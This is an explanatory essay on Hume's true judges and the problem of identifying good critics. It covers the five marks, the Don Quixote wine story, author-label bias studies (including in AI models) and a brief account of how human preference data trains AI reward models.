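# Hume's true judges and the problem of identifying good critics

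## What is Hume's true judge, and what problem was he meant to solve?

In the philosophy of art, a true judge is a critic whose taste other people have reason to treat as a standard for their own. The term comes from David Hume's 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume said a true judge has five qualities: delicacy, practice, comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense. He thought that when critics who have all five agree about a poem or a painting, their agreement settles whether the work is good.

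Hume wrote his essay on taste in some haste to fill out a planned book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*. He had withdrawn two pieces from the book, on suicide and on the immortality of the soul, and the publisher told him that the rest was too thin to bind. Over the next twenty years he made nearly two hundred small corrections to the essay, most of them to the punctuation, but did not change the argument.

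Hume's argument starts with the claim that people differ about art even more than they notice, because their shared vocabulary of praise hides the disagreement. All speakers of a language must applaud elegance in writing and condemn affectation, since the words themselves carry approval or blame. But this agreement vanishes when critics have to say which books are elegant. In science, by contrast, people who seem to disagree often find that they agreed all along once they explain their terms.

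### Sentiment and judgment

For Hume, taste is the capacity to respond to things with approval or disapproval. He calls this response a sentiment and distinguishes it sharply from a judgment of fact. If a thousand people hold different opinions about the height of a mountain, only one opinion can be right, because the mountain's height doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. But a thousand readers can feel differently about a poem without any of them being mistaken, because a feeling does not describe the poem. "Beauty is no quality in things themselves," Hume writes; it exists in the mind of whoever contemplates them. This view leads easily to the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes. The same dish may be sweet to one person and bitter to another, and it would be pointless to ask which it really is.

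Hume attributes this reasoning to "a species of philosophy", as if it were someone else's, but he accepts its premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never gives up the view that sentiment alone makes a thing beautiful, or that sentiments are neither true nor false. He resists the conclusion that one person's taste is as good as another's, because it would make criticism pointless. A critic who calls a piece of music beautiful seems to be recommending it, and merely reporting the critic's own pleasure would not recommend it.

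Hume answers the proverb by comparing two poets, John Ogilby and John Milton. Ogilby was a seventeenth-century dancing master, mapmaker and translator of Virgil and Homer, whose verse both Dryden and Pope had mocked. Hume says that calling Ogilby Milton's equal in genius is as extravagant as calling a mole-hill as high as Teneriffe, the volcanic peak in the Canary Islands. He grants that some people may prefer Ogilby, but says that nobody pays attention to them. In his view, the idea that all tastes are equal sounds reasonable when two works are close in merit but is absurd when they are far apart.

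The comparison shows that people who talk about books do not really believe all tastes are equal, but it gives no reason to think that Milton's admirers are right. Hume's other pair of authors in the same sentence suggests that a ranking that seems too obvious to need an argument may only reflect the taste of one's own circle. He thought it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan, who wrote *The Pilgrim's Progress*, as the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison. Against him, *Hume, Newton and ‘the Hill called Difficulty’* (2010) cites the many eighteenth-century reprints of Bunyan's book and Samuel Johnson's remark that its long and general popularity was the best evidence of its merit.

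So Hume needs a theory. *Not Circular* (Windsor, 2023) describes its task as reconciling the intuition that beauty exists only in feeling with the intuition that some people's feelings about art are better than others'. This aim is fairly modest, since Hume says it would be enough to prove that "the taste of all individuals is not upon an equal footing".

### From the rules of art to the five marks

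Hume begins with the rules of art, by which he means generalisations about what pleases and displeases in a work. Like the rules of any practical science, they rest on experience and can't be deduced from first principles. Hume describes them as "general observations, concerning what has been universally found to please". A rule is therefore mistaken if it condemns what pleases. His example is the Italian poet Ariosto, whose stories wander and interrupt one another. Hume thinks readers enjoy Ariosto in spite of this, because the expression is so forceful and the invention so various. But if readers enjoyed the wandering itself, it would not be a fault, and critics would have to drop the rule against it.

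These observations are hard to make because a reader who is restless, inattentive or jealous of the author may feel nothing when reading a fine poem. A single reading is therefore weak evidence of a poem's quality. Hume looks to works that have continued to please after the fashions and rivalries around them ended, a standard later writers call the test of time. His example is Homer, who pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleases readers in Paris and London.

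Hume infers from Homer's long success that human minds share certain principles of taste. Because of the way people are made, some forms and qualities tend to please them and others tend to displease them. People with the same principles ought to like the same books, yet they often do not. Hume attributes this to defects in the observer. A man with a fever does not trust his palate to judge flavours, and a man with jaundice does not claim to judge colours. Hume took colour, like beauty, to exist only in the perceiver, and yet people call the colour that a healthy eye sees in daylight the true one. A standard of beauty could work in the same way. What a sound observer feels in good conditions would count as the proper response, although nothing in the object makes the feeling true.

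Everything then hangs on the word "sound". A doctor can diagnose jaundice without asking the patient about colours, and Hume needs some comparable description of a healthy taste. The five marks supply it:

- Delicacy is the ability to notice small or mixed qualities in a work and to respond to them with feeling.
- Practice is long acquaintance with a particular art, together with more than one reading of the work in hand.
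- Comparison is the habit of weighing works of different kinds and degrees of merit against one another.
- Freedom from prejudice means setting aside friendship, enmity and local custom, and taking up the point of view that the work supposes.
- Good sense is the power to follow how the parts of a work fit together and how well they serve its purpose.

Most people lack at least one of these, so true judges are rare even in the most polished ages. Hume writes that the "joint verdict" of those who have them all, wherever and whenever they live, is "the true standard of taste and beauty".

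Hume also thinks that no standard can settle some disagreements about taste. Two people of sound taste may differ, without either being at fault, because of temperament or because of the country and century they live in. Ovid may be a reader's favourite at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty.

### A rule or a decision

By this point the essay seems to contain two standards. Hume initially asks for "a rule, by which the various sentiments of men may be reconciled", then lowers the demand to "at least, a decision" that confirms one sentiment and condemns another. The rules of art seem to be the rule, and the true judges' joint verdict seems to be the decision. He never explains how the two are related.

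The philosopher Jeffrey Wieand argued that the rules must be the real standard, because critics can make mistakes and a verdict that can be mistaken has to be judged against something else. The judges would then be a practical guide to what the rules are. Shelley (1994), in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste*, disagrees. Wieand had taken Hume's demand for a *joint* verdict as a sign that single judges err, but Shelley finds another reason for it. Suppose that A and B disagree about a novel and a true judge sides with A. B can reply that the difference is a blameless one, like the difference between Ovid's reader and Horace's. This reply gets weaker with each additional judge who sides with A, so the number of judges can matter even if none of them has made a mistake.

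Shelley argues that Hume still wants rules because they apply more widely than verdicts. A verdict settles one dispute about one novel, whereas a rule about some feature of novels would help in every dispute where that feature matters. But Hume states hardly any rules. Windsor has to take an example from another of Hume's books, the rule that painters and sculptors should balance a figure on its centre of gravity, since a badly balanced one makes the viewer think of falling and pain. Shelley concludes that Hume prefers the rules but has more confidence in the judges, whose marks he can at least list.

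Shelley admits a difficulty with this reading. If the joint verdict is the standard, a true judge can never be wrong, and no living critic is like that. Perfect judges could not settle actual disputes because nobody could consult them, while real judges make mistakes and disagree. Philosophers who take Hume's judges to be perfect often call them "ideal critics", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the phrase does not occur in Hume. Others dispute that he had perfect judges in mind, and the text gives them some support, since Hume describes people of delicate taste as members of society whose enthusiasm wins converts for good authors. Philosophers also still disagree about how the two standards are related. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the joint verdict is the standard because it includes the judges' blameless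 differences, and that convergence is irrelevant.

The choice between the two standards matters less to someone with a dispute to settle than it does to scholars. A full set of rules would let a reader assess a poem without knowing any critics, but Hume provides no such set, so the reader has to find the judges and rely on them. Hume himself asks, "By what marks are they to be known? How distinguish them from pretenders?" He calls the questions embarrassing and answers them briefly. He says that whether a particular person has good sense and a delicate imagination is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence as they do about other facts. Critics of the essay call this circular, arguing that nobody can recognise such a person without already knowing which works are good. Hume's own confidence seems to waver, since he describes the better judges in one paragraph as "difficult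 to be particularly pitched upon" and says two paragraphs later that men of delicate taste are "easily to be distinguished in society".

### Preferences as training data

Companies that train AI models have a version of the same difficulty, because they hire people, called raters, to say which outputs are better. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks one, and the records of many such choices make up the preference data. According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers then fit a reward model, which gives every output a score so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters will choose the higher one. On the usual formula, a gap of one point means about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the AI model until its outputs score well. The formula treats all raters as if they shared one scale of preference,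 although, as Liu and colleagues point out, raters differ in expertise, attention and values. For some requests a developer can check the raters against a gold answer, one fixed in advance as correct. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which does not. For the poems, the reward model learns whatever taste its raters have, so the developer determines that taste by choosing the raters. Spotting mistakes is also not enough to predict raters' preferences. For *Beyond Correctness* (2025), researchers collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts and matched each pair for accuracy and length. Standard reward models picked the text that human raters had preferred 52.7 per cent of the time, compared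 with 50 per cent by chance, though the best of the models that reason before scoring reached 81.8 per cent on the English pairs. The researchers first had to decide whose preferences would count. They used eleven raters who had all passed a test in critiquing sample texts, with justifications that had to fit the researchers' own scoring guide, and had then practised on 50 "consensus examples".

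## What do practice, comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense require?

Hume names five marks of a true judge. Delicacy is the talent itself, and the other four either train it or keep it working properly. Those four can help someone find a true judge only if that person can check them before knowing which works are good. They look easier to check from outside than delicacy does, since a critic's reading history or grasp of a plot seems to be an ordinary matter of fact, but some of them meet this condition much better than others.

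### Practice and comparison

According to Hume, people who meet an unfamiliar kind of art have only an obscure and confused feeling about it. At most they can say, with hesitation, that the whole thing is beautiful or ugly. With experience, critics begin to feel the merits and faults of each part and can say what kind of merit each one is. Hume thinks they acquire this skill as artists acquire theirs, by practice. He also wants critics to return to the particular work, because a first reading comes with a "flutter or hurry of thought". Some showy writing, he adds, pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. Psychologists have since tested something like this claim by showing people the same pictures repeatedly.

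An observer can count the novels a critic has read without having any opinion about which of them are good, but the count is weak evidence. Kwok (2014), in *Reading Hume's 'Of the Standard of Taste'*, distinguishes how much a critic has practised from how well. We assess how well critics have practised by how well they now judge, and to do that we already need some idea of the right verdicts.

Comparison requires a critic to know both better and worse works. Hume says that even the coarsest painting has some brightness of colour and some likeness to its subject, so a viewer who knows nothing better may admire it greatly. Someone who knows the best works of the kind finds it painful to look at. Critics who have made no comparisons therefore admire trivial beauties that are closer to being faults. Hume's example of the inexperienced viewer is "a peasant or Indian", which suggests he thought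 he could recognise narrow experience without asking. An observer can list the works a critic has seen, but has to rank them to check that they include better and worse ones. Hume partly avoids this problem by asking for acquaintance with works "admired in different ages and nations", because an observer can look up whether people admired a work without sharing their admiration. Even so, the philosopher Peter Kivy counted practice and comparison as the two marks that depend on already knowing which works are good.

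The philosopher Peter Jones pointed out that practice and comparison are procedures for improving perception, whereas delicacy, good sense and freedom from prejudice are traits of a person. The distinction matters because people can go through a procedure and get nothing from it. As Windsor notes, practice and comparison do not make a true judge of someone who lacks delicacy. Someone who has reviewed theatre for forty years has had many chances to improve, but may not have done so. Kwok suggests that people learn the value of practice by comparing what they now think of a work with what they used to think. That may persuade critics that they have improved, but it gives outsiders very little evidence of it.

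### Good sense

Hume uses "good sense" to mean sound reasoning. The parts of a complex work depend on one another, and readers must hold them in mind together to see whether they are consistent. Critics must also know a work's purpose and judge how well its means serve that purpose. Hume says that oratory aims to persuade, history to instruct, and poetry to please through the passions and the imagination. Critics must also notice whether the characters in a tragedy reason and act as such people would. Those without good sense miss the beauties of design and reasoning, which Hume ranks above all others.

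Good sense is the easiest of the four marks to test. A teacher who asks why Iago wants Othello to see the handkerchief in another man's hands is testing good sense, and the answer is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of the play. Windsor accepts that good sense and freedom from prejudice can both be checked against matters of fact, because they belong to reasoning and not to taste. Kwok objects that examiners need good sense to mark the answers, and somebody else would have to establish that they have it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify *perfect* good sense, but much less serious for comparing two critics, since one can explain a reading to the other, who may then see that it makes better sense of the book.

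Hume goes further and says that a man of sense with experience of an art can nearly always judge its beauty. If he were right, a comprehension test and a reading list would together identify most of the true judges. Some evidence suggests that such a test would miss something. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million preference judgments on 2.8 million texts, including prizes, editors' decisions and readers' votes. They trained some AI models to predict these judgments from the texts, and others only from scores on explicit criteria. They estimate that explicit criteria capture at least 85 per cent of the preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, but only 61 to 85 per cent in humour, creative writing and peer review. Good sense deals largely with what a critic can state and defend, so a test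 of it would probably miss part of what readers respond to in fiction. It is unclear how much this counts against Hume, because votes and prizes are not the verdicts of true judges.

### Freedom from prejudice

Unprejudiced critics, as Hume describes them, forget their own circumstances and adopt the point of view the work assumes. For example, an orator whose audience distrusts him has to win its goodwill before he can argue, and a foreign critic who later reads the speech must keep that audience in mind. Prejudiced critics keep their own point of view, so the beauties of the work fail to affect them as they should, and their sentiments are, in Hume's word, "perverted".

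Near the end of the essay Hume limits the demand that critics adopt the original audience's point of view. Readers should get used to princesses who fetch water and kings who cook their own dinner, just as nobody throws out an ancestor's portrait because of the ruff. But when a poet describes vicious conduct without condemning it, Hume says he cannot and should not share the poet's feelings. He counts the missing condemnation as a real fault, even in Homer. Yet Homer composed for people who shared his values, so the critic apparently has to both adopt and refuse their point of view. Christopher MacLachlan found this contradiction so plain that he took the whole essay to be ironic.

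Winegar (2011), in *Good Sense, Art, and Morality in Hume's 'Of the Standard of Taste'*, argues that there is no contradiction, because Hume gives good sense the job of controlling prejudice. Hume condemns prejudiced critics for being obstinate and rash. Dismissing a play because its heroes cook is rash, since no standard makes cooking wrong, but a reader who recoils from a poem that glorifies murder can appeal to a moral standard. On this view, praise of a murderer strikes sensible readers as a kind of bad argument, so it does not move them. Michelle Mason had earlier proposed that judges who enter imaginatively into foreign customs have shown that they are not prejudiced, and may therefore keep their own morals. Winegar replies that overcoming some prejudices does not excuse keeping others. Mason's account also leaves open the possibility that only Homer's contemporaries can be true judges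 of Homer.

Winegar's solution fits Hume's text better than Mason's, but it makes freedom from prejudice harder to check. The solution works only if the critic's moral standard is correct, and Hume asks only that the critic be "confident of the rectitude" of that standard. The Parisian audiences who applauded the religious zeal in Corneille's *Polyeucte* and Racine's *Athalie* were presumably confident of theirs too, but Hume thought the zeal disfigured both plays. An observer would have to settle a moral question before deciding whether Hume or the audiences were prejudiced. Philosophers who hold that a moral flaw can be an artistic flaw often claim Hume as an ally, though Dadlez and Bicknell (2013) question how close his views are to theirs.

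### Two tests of prejudice

Prejudice about authors is easier to study, because an experimenter can change the name on a text and keep the words the same. If verdicts then change, the experimenter can conclude that the name caused the difference without knowing whether the text is good.

In 1975 Chuck Ross, a freelance writer in Los Angeles, sent four publishers 21 pages of *Steps*, a novel by Jerzy Kosinski that had won the National Book Award in 1969. All four rejected them. Kosinski advised him to try the whole book, and two years later Ross did so under the name Erik Demos. According to Time's *Polish Joke*, fourteen publishers and thirteen literary agents failed to recognise it, including Random House, which had published the novel. Houghton Mifflin, another of Kosinski's publishers, replied that the manuscript brought Kosinski to mind but did not add up to a satisfactory whole.

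Ross's experiment is a weak test of prejudice. He sent no copies under Kosinski's name, so the rejections can't be compared with verdicts on the same book under his name. Some recipients never read the book. One agent had no time for unsolicited fiction, and another's office had no record of receiving it. Others were considering whether it would sell. The rejections are evidence of poor taste only if *Steps* is a good novel, and the prize jury may have been wrong to think it was.

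Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, made the comparison that Ross did not. They took thirty passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial story about a bus passenger in many styles, and had the AI model GPT-4 write its own version of each. For each of five pairs, 556 people then chose the passage that better fitted the named style. Without author labels, they chose the AI passage 55.3 per cent of the time. They chose it 47.8 per cent of the time when the labels were correct, and 61.5 per cent when the labels were swapped so that the AI passage carried Queneau's name. Swapping the labels therefore raised the AI passages' share by 13.7 percentage points.

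Thirteen AI models did the same task, and the labels affected them more. They chose the AI passage 29.8 per cent of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1 per cent when they were swapped. In a second experiment the models explained their choices, and their reasons changed with the labels. One model praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when the passage was labelled as his and called them excessive when it was labelled as an AI's.

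The human label named Queneau and his translator, so people may have been deferring to a famous author rather than to human authorship in general. Haverals and Martin found the same effect with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they tested these only on AI models. The difference hardly matters for Hume's purposes, since either influence would be a prejudice. The human readers showed the opposite effect in one exercise, which required avoiding the letter "e". GPT-4's version broke this rule nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose that version when it was correctly labelled, but only six of 33 did when it carried Queneau's name. The samples are small, but the results suggest that labels matter less when readers can check a rule for themselves.

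This design is better at showing that prejudice exists than at identifying people who are free of it. No participant saw the same pair under both sets of labels, so the results describe groups rather than individuals. Testing one critic would require many texts with randomly assigned names. Even that test would cover only prejudice about authors, and a critic could pass it but still fail to take account of the customs of another century.

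| Mark | Error without it | What an observer could check | Must the observer know which works are good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Confused, hesitant verdicts | Time spent with the art, number of rereadings | Not for the amount, but for how much the critic gained |
| Comparison | Admiration for trivial beauties | Range of works known | Partly, to confirm that the range includes better and worse works |
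| Freedom from prejudice | Distorted feelings | Whether verdicts change with the author's name | No, though some cases turn on a moral question |
| Good sense | Missing the design and reasoning | Answers about plot, argument and purpose | No |

### Additions to the list

Some philosophers think that a critic could have all five marks and still fall short. In *Two Thumbs Up* (2020), Stephanie Ross adds imaginative fluency and emotional responsiveness. PopMatters' review of the book, *What Has a Real Critic Got to Offer?*, quotes her reasons. She thinks imagination takes a critic beyond what is there to perceive, and can do so correctly or incorrectly, for instance by following or ignoring the artist's intentions. She thinks critics also need some emotional experience of their own and knowledge of how people in their own society and in distant ones understand emotion. Paul Guyer supports her,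 noting that Alexander Gerard and James Beattie, who wrote on taste in Scotland soon after Hume, supplemented his account in the same way.

These are additions only if delicacy doesn't already include them. Stephanie Ross takes delicacy to be a power of perception, while Windsor thinks Hume's delicacy involves both imagination and feeling. In either case, emotional responsiveness is hard to test. A reader who doesn't cry at the death of Little Nell in Dickens may be cold, or may have noticed that the scene is sentimental. An observer can't tell which without first deciding whether the scene is good.

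Víctor Durà-Vilà adds courage to Hume's list, and argues in *The Virtue of Aesthetic Courage* (2020) that nobody can have any aesthetic virtue without it. One good reason to add it is that Hume's marks mostly concern what critics feel, while other people can only go by what critics say. A critic with all five marks may be bored by a celebrated novel, praise it anyway and so mislead readers. Courage is also fairly easy to test, by comparing what critics write in private with what they write after hearing the majority's opinion.

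### Real people or ideal figures

Stephanie Ross holds that Hume's judges are real people, because practice and comparison come only from years of looking and reading. Shelley holds that the judges are ideal, because Hume speaks of perfections, and Shelley takes a perfection to be something a critic has completely or not at all.

Nobody can consult an imaginary critic, and the ideal reading has other problems too. Hume explains the fame of great authors by saying that people of delicate taste admired them first and then converted others. Imaginary judges convert nobody, so there would be no established masterpieces from which to derive the rules of art. Shelley suggests solving this problem by requiring only that the first admirer judged truly on that one occasion, but he sees no similar solution for settling disputes. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, adds that people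 are unlikely to know reliably how even an ideal version of *themselves* would respond to a work, because refining one's taste changes one's character and because personal history affects appreciation.

Kwok accepts that nobody can know whether a critic has the marks in their perfect form. A perfectly practised critic would be one whom no further practice could improve, and nobody can know that in advance. Kwok compares the true judge to the idea of perfect equality in geometry, as Hume explains it in his *Treatise*. People correct their measurements with better and better instruments, and then imagine a final correction that no instrument could make. Hume calls that standard useless. People can still compare actual critics. If one critic gets a second to see a beauty that the second had missed, the second has evidence that the first has more delicate taste. But the second critic finds this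 out only after accepting the first's judgment, and Kwok concludes that the mark of a better judge is generally better judgments. Kwok thus gives up on using the marks to find the judges, and the conclusion fits badly with Hume's statement that whether someone has good sense is a question of fact.

Treating the judges as real people who have the marks to different degrees preserves that hope, but it means accepting that they will disagree. The philosopher Malcolm Budd accused Hume of "blithe optimism" for expecting his judges to respond alike, and saw no reason why two people with all the marks should feel the same about a work. Shelley answers in *Hume and the Joint Verdict of True Judges* (2013) that true judges never disagree. The blog post *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2016) finds his reply to such objections basically right but this claim rather extreme, and it is hard to see how anyone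 could make it about living critics. Stephanie Ross instead requires critics to assess only the types of work that can interest them. The reviewer for PopMatters objects that nearly all critics already do this and still disagree. When real critics disagree about a novel, one side may be mistaken, or the two may differ blamelessly in temperament. A reader who knows only that both sides have the marks cannot tell which.

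## What does the story of Sancho's kinsmen show about delicacy of taste?

Hume says that everyone claims to have delicacy, so he sets out to define it more exactly than earlier writers had. He does this with a story about wine from *Don Quixote*, in which two critics pass a test that any bystander can check.

### The wine and the key

In Hume's version, Sancho Panza boasts to another squire that good judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once gave their opinion of a large cask of wine that people expected to be excellent because it was old and of a good vintage. The first tasted it, thought it over and said it was good, apart from a slight taste of leather. The second also called it good, but noticed a taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them, but then somebody emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

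Cervantes tells the story differently in part II, chapter 13 of the novel (*In which is continued the adventure of the Knight of the Grove* in the Standard Ebooks edition). One kinsman touches the wine with the tip of his tongue, and the other only smells it. The first says it has a flavour of iron, and the second says it has a stronger flavour of cordovan, a fine leather. Nobody laughs, but the owner insists that the cask was clean. A small key turns up only after the wine has been sold, when somebody cleans the cask.

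Christopher MacLachlan argues in *Hume and the Standard of Taste* that these changes shift the interest away from the kinsmen's astonishing sensitivity and towards their dispute with other people. Hume also has the kinsmen give verdicts on the wine and treat the leather and the iron as reasons to think less of it, a change that matters more to his argument. In Cervantes, the kinsmen are supposed to say whether the wine is good or bad, but they only name flavours.

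### What the key proves

The key on a leather thong found in the wine is strong evidence that there was leather and iron to taste. The kinsmen named both before anyone knew they were there, and people with dull palates could confirm them by looking. An examiner can test wine tasters or raters of AI outputs the same way, by planting a known flaw and seeing who finds it. Real wine judges may not do as well as Sancho's kinsmen.

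Neither kinsman fully meets Hume's definition of delicacy, which requires senses exact enough "to perceive every ingredient in the composition". One tasted only the leather and the other only the iron, so it took both men to detect both flavours. (In Cervantes's version, the second kinsman may have done better, since a "stronger" flavour of leather suggests that he noticed both.) The need to combine their findings gives Hume a reason, unrelated to blameless differences between critics, for wanting a joint verdict.

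The key does not prove that leather and iron make the wine worse. Suppose a third relative had tasted the leather and liked it, as some drinkers of old red wine do. Finding the key would have vindicated him just as well. Windsor points out that nothing in the story connects the taste of leather and iron with the quality of the wine. Everyone already agreed that the wine was good, and the key has no bearing on that verdict. To show that the kinsmen had found a fault, Hume also needs a general claim, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's suggestion that an aftertaste of iron or leather reduces the pleasure of an otherwise good wine.

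### Rules of art as the key

Hume thinks the rules of art supply such claims. Producing a rule, he writes, "is like finding the key with the leathern thong". In an actual poem or painting, the qualities that naturally please or displease often occur in small amounts, mixed with others, and someone with dull taste doesn't feel them. The rules describe the effect of the same qualities when they occur alone and strongly enough for nearly everyone to feel them. Similarly, a cook and an assistant could agree that a spoonful of salt spoils a custard, and the cook could then test whether the assistant notices a pinch.

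A rule does not make anyone's taste delicate. The kinsmen would have had equally good palates if nobody had ever emptied the cask, but they would have found it harder to convince the people who laughed. Hume wants rules for the same purpose, because without them a bad critic can always insist on his own feeling. His method for silencing such a critic has three steps:

1. The good critic states a principle of art that the bad critic accepts.
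2. The good critic gives examples in which the bad critic already feels the principle at work.
3. The good critic shows that the same principle applies to the disputed case, where the bad critic felt nothing.

The bad critic "must conclude", according to Hume, that the fault lies in himself and that he lacks delicacy.

Hume gives no example, but a mixed metaphor can provide one. Suppose a reader admires this sentence in a novel: "The rumour took root in the village, and by evening it had swept away the last of her friends." A friend finds it clumsy and starts with the principle that the images in a sentence should fit together. Timothy Costelloe has drawn a similar principle of coherence from Hume's remarks on poetry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The reader accepts the principle. The friend then offers a glaring case: "The minister has steered the economy out of the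 woods and back on to the rails." The reader laughs, because nobody steers a ship through a wood or along a railway. The friend then returns to the first sentence and points out that roots hold a plant in one place, whereas only something like a flood sweeps people away. The reader had missed the clash because they had pictured neither the plant nor the flood.

In this example, the clash of images corresponds to the key, since anyone can find it on the page once they know where to look. The rule adds that the clash is a fault, which the key could not show.

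*Hume and the Standard of Taste* raises two doubts about the comparison. The first is how a principle comes to be "avowed", and by whom. Hume's answer depends on works that people have admired for centuries. MacLachlan's second doubt is that the kinsmen were in the minority and the key proved them right, whereas a critic who appeals to an agreed rule has the majority on his side. This doubt is less serious than it looks, because even if people agree about glaring cases like the minister and the economy, the friend may be the only person who notices anything wrong with the rumour.

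A more serious problem is that the reader can avoid the conclusion in other ways. The reader could say that the rule does not apply because "took root" is so worn that nobody pictures a plant. Windsor thinks Hume's "must" is too strong for a similar reason. Unnatural proportions may be a blemish in an Italian baroque painting but not in a cubist one. Hamlet wonders whether to take arms against a sea of troubles, and few readers think the speech is worse for it. The reader could also reject the rule itself. Hume admits in his discussion of Ariosto that whatever pleases cannot be a fault, so the reader's pleasure in the sentence is some evidence against the rule. The method shows that the reader's responses are inconsistent, but not which of them to give up. It does not work at all on someone who enjoys the sentence about the minister.

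Windsor answers that the evidence builds up over many cases. Two visitors to the National Gallery in London might argue about Caravaggio. One points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* a disciple's outstretched far hand is too large for its distance from the viewer, which the other had not noticed. One such observation proves little, since Caravaggio may have wanted a large hand. But if the first visitor keeps pointing out things that the second missed and then acknowledges, the second has growing reason to think the first has more delicate taste. Windsor adds that admiring a masterpiece is no test of delicacy, because nearly everyone admires it, just as everyone liked the wine.

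This is a reasonable way to compare two people, although it probably works better for faults than for beauties. The leather, the iron and the oversized hand are all blemishes. It is harder to prove to someone that a line of verse is moving because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, applying a rule may produce a belief about a work but not the feeling. A reader may grant that a metaphor is mixed and still enjoy the sentence. Hume is more hopeful, since he thinks many people can enjoy a fine stroke once somebody points it out. Windsor replies that pointing it out does not help people whose imaginations are too dull to feel that the stroke is fine.

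### Perception or imagination

Philosophers disagree about what kind of ability the story illustrates. Paul Guyer takes delicacy to be "perfection of perceptual discrimination", and Peter Jones and James Shelley read Hume similarly. On this reading, a delicate critic notices what is in the work, and others can check the critic's report by looking closely at the work.

Dabney Townsend, Theodore Gracyk and Windsor take delicacy to be mainly a power of imagination. Hume introduces it as "delicacy of imagination", though he also speaks interchangeably of delicate taste and delicate sentiment. Gracyk argues in *Delicacy in Hume's Theory of Taste* (2011) that this delicacy is distinct from delicacy of perception, and that it leaves Hume with unresolved difficulties in defending a standard of taste.

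Windsor gives the most direct argument for the second reading. Many of the "ingredients" of a work of art are not in it the way the key was in the cask. A reader sees only marks on a page and has to imagine the rest. Windsor finds something similar in music, citing a passage in Hume's *Treatise* about a musician whose ear grows more delicate every day. The musician forms the notion of a perfect octave without being able to say where this standard comes from. Windsor concludes that a delicate ear hears an octave, not merely the separate sounds in it.

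An instrument could still check the octave, because the upper note vibrates twice as fast as the lower one, but none can check the irony in the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, where the narrator declares it a universal truth that a rich single man must want a wife. All readers see the same words, but some hear mockery and others a plain statement. An examiner who wants to know which readers have understood the sentence must decide what they ought to have imagined. The rest of the novel supports the mocking reading, but the examiner needs some imagination to see that too, so bystanders can't settle the question just by looking, as they could when the cask was emptied.

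Feeling is harder still to test. Hume denies delicacy to people if small qualities don't affect them with "a sensible delight or uneasiness", so noticing those qualities isn't enough. A copy editor who finds every mixed metaphor in a manuscript and doesn't mind any of them would pass a test of perception but not one of feeling. As Windsor notes, only people's feelings can show which qualities naturally cause approval or disapproval.

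The perceptual reading fits the story of the wine and Hume's talk of fine and exact organs. The imaginative reading better fits literature, which supplies most of the essay's examples. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear what delicacy of imagination is, or how it leads a critic to a more settled view of a work. If the imaginative reading is right, tests with planted ingredients measure only part of delicacy, and perhaps the less important part for a critic of novels.

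### Delicacy of passion

Peter Kivy proposed to avoid the problem by looking for delicacy outside art. He relied on an earlier essay by Hume, *Of the Delicacy of Taste and Passion*, which describes people who feel lively joy at good fortune, piercing grief at misfortune, and resentment at the smallest injury. Hume calls this delicacy of passion and says that delicacy of taste "very much resembles" it (Econlib edition). Kivy inferred that people with delicacy of passion are likely to have delicacy of taste too. If he is right, an observer with no opinion about art could identify promising critics by how they react to an insult or good news.

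Windsor makes two objections. The first is that Hume recommends delicacy of taste as the cure for delicacy of passion. For people who suffer too much from the accidents of life, he advises an interest in books and pictures, which are more under their control. This advice would make little sense if such people usually had delicate taste already. The cure also makes Kivy's test unreliable, because Hume expects those who take it to lose some of their delicacy of passion, so a calm person might have either dull feelings or a highly cultivated taste. In his earlier essay, Hume goes on to soften this claim, saying that taste strengthens the tender passions and weakens only the rough ones. An observer could perhaps look for tenderness instead, but Hume also says there that fine taste depends on strong sense, which tender people may lack.

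Windsor's second objection, which resembles one that Noël Carroll made in 1984, is that the two kinds of delicacy are different abilities. People with delicate passions respond more strongly to events that everyone notices, while people with delicate taste notice things in a work that others miss. This objection is less convincing than the first, because touchy people also notice things that others miss, such as a slight coolness in a greeting. But they may still fail to notice the rhythm of a sentence, and the only reason Kivy gives to expect otherwise is Hume's remark that the two delicacies are alike.

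### The supertaster puzzle

Hume compares taste in art with taste in the mouth, though Meskin and Robson note that some philosophers doubt the analogy. Research on taste in the mouth has since found people who detect more than others do and like some foods less. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Matter of Taste* traces the discovery to Linda Bartoshuk of Yale University, who was studying saccharin. Most people found it sweet, but some noticed a bitter aftertaste. Bartoshuk then tested hundreds of volunteers and found that about one in four were unusually sensitive, and she named them supertasters. Some of them may have 16 times more papillae, the small bumps on the tongue that hold taste buds, according to The Psychologist's *Day 4 of Digest Super Week* (2013). Discover's *Tourist in a Taste Lab* reports that salt tastes saltier to supertasters, sour things taste sharper, and alcohol burns more.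 They may avoid coffee, beer, grapefruit and broccoli because these taste bitter to them.

Supertasters resemble Sancho's kinsmen, since the bitterness they report comes from something that really is in the coffee. But few people would accept that a supertaster who pushes the cup away is right about the coffee and the people enjoying it are wrong, which would follow if finer detection meant better judgment.

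Hume's essay does not make clear whether supertasters should set the standard of taste, because two of its comparisons suggest different standards. His discussion of delicacy favours supertasters, since he says the best palate is the one that misses nothing. For colour, however, he takes the standard from how things look to a healthy person in daylight, and health does not separate supertasters from the majority who taste less, since both groups are healthy.

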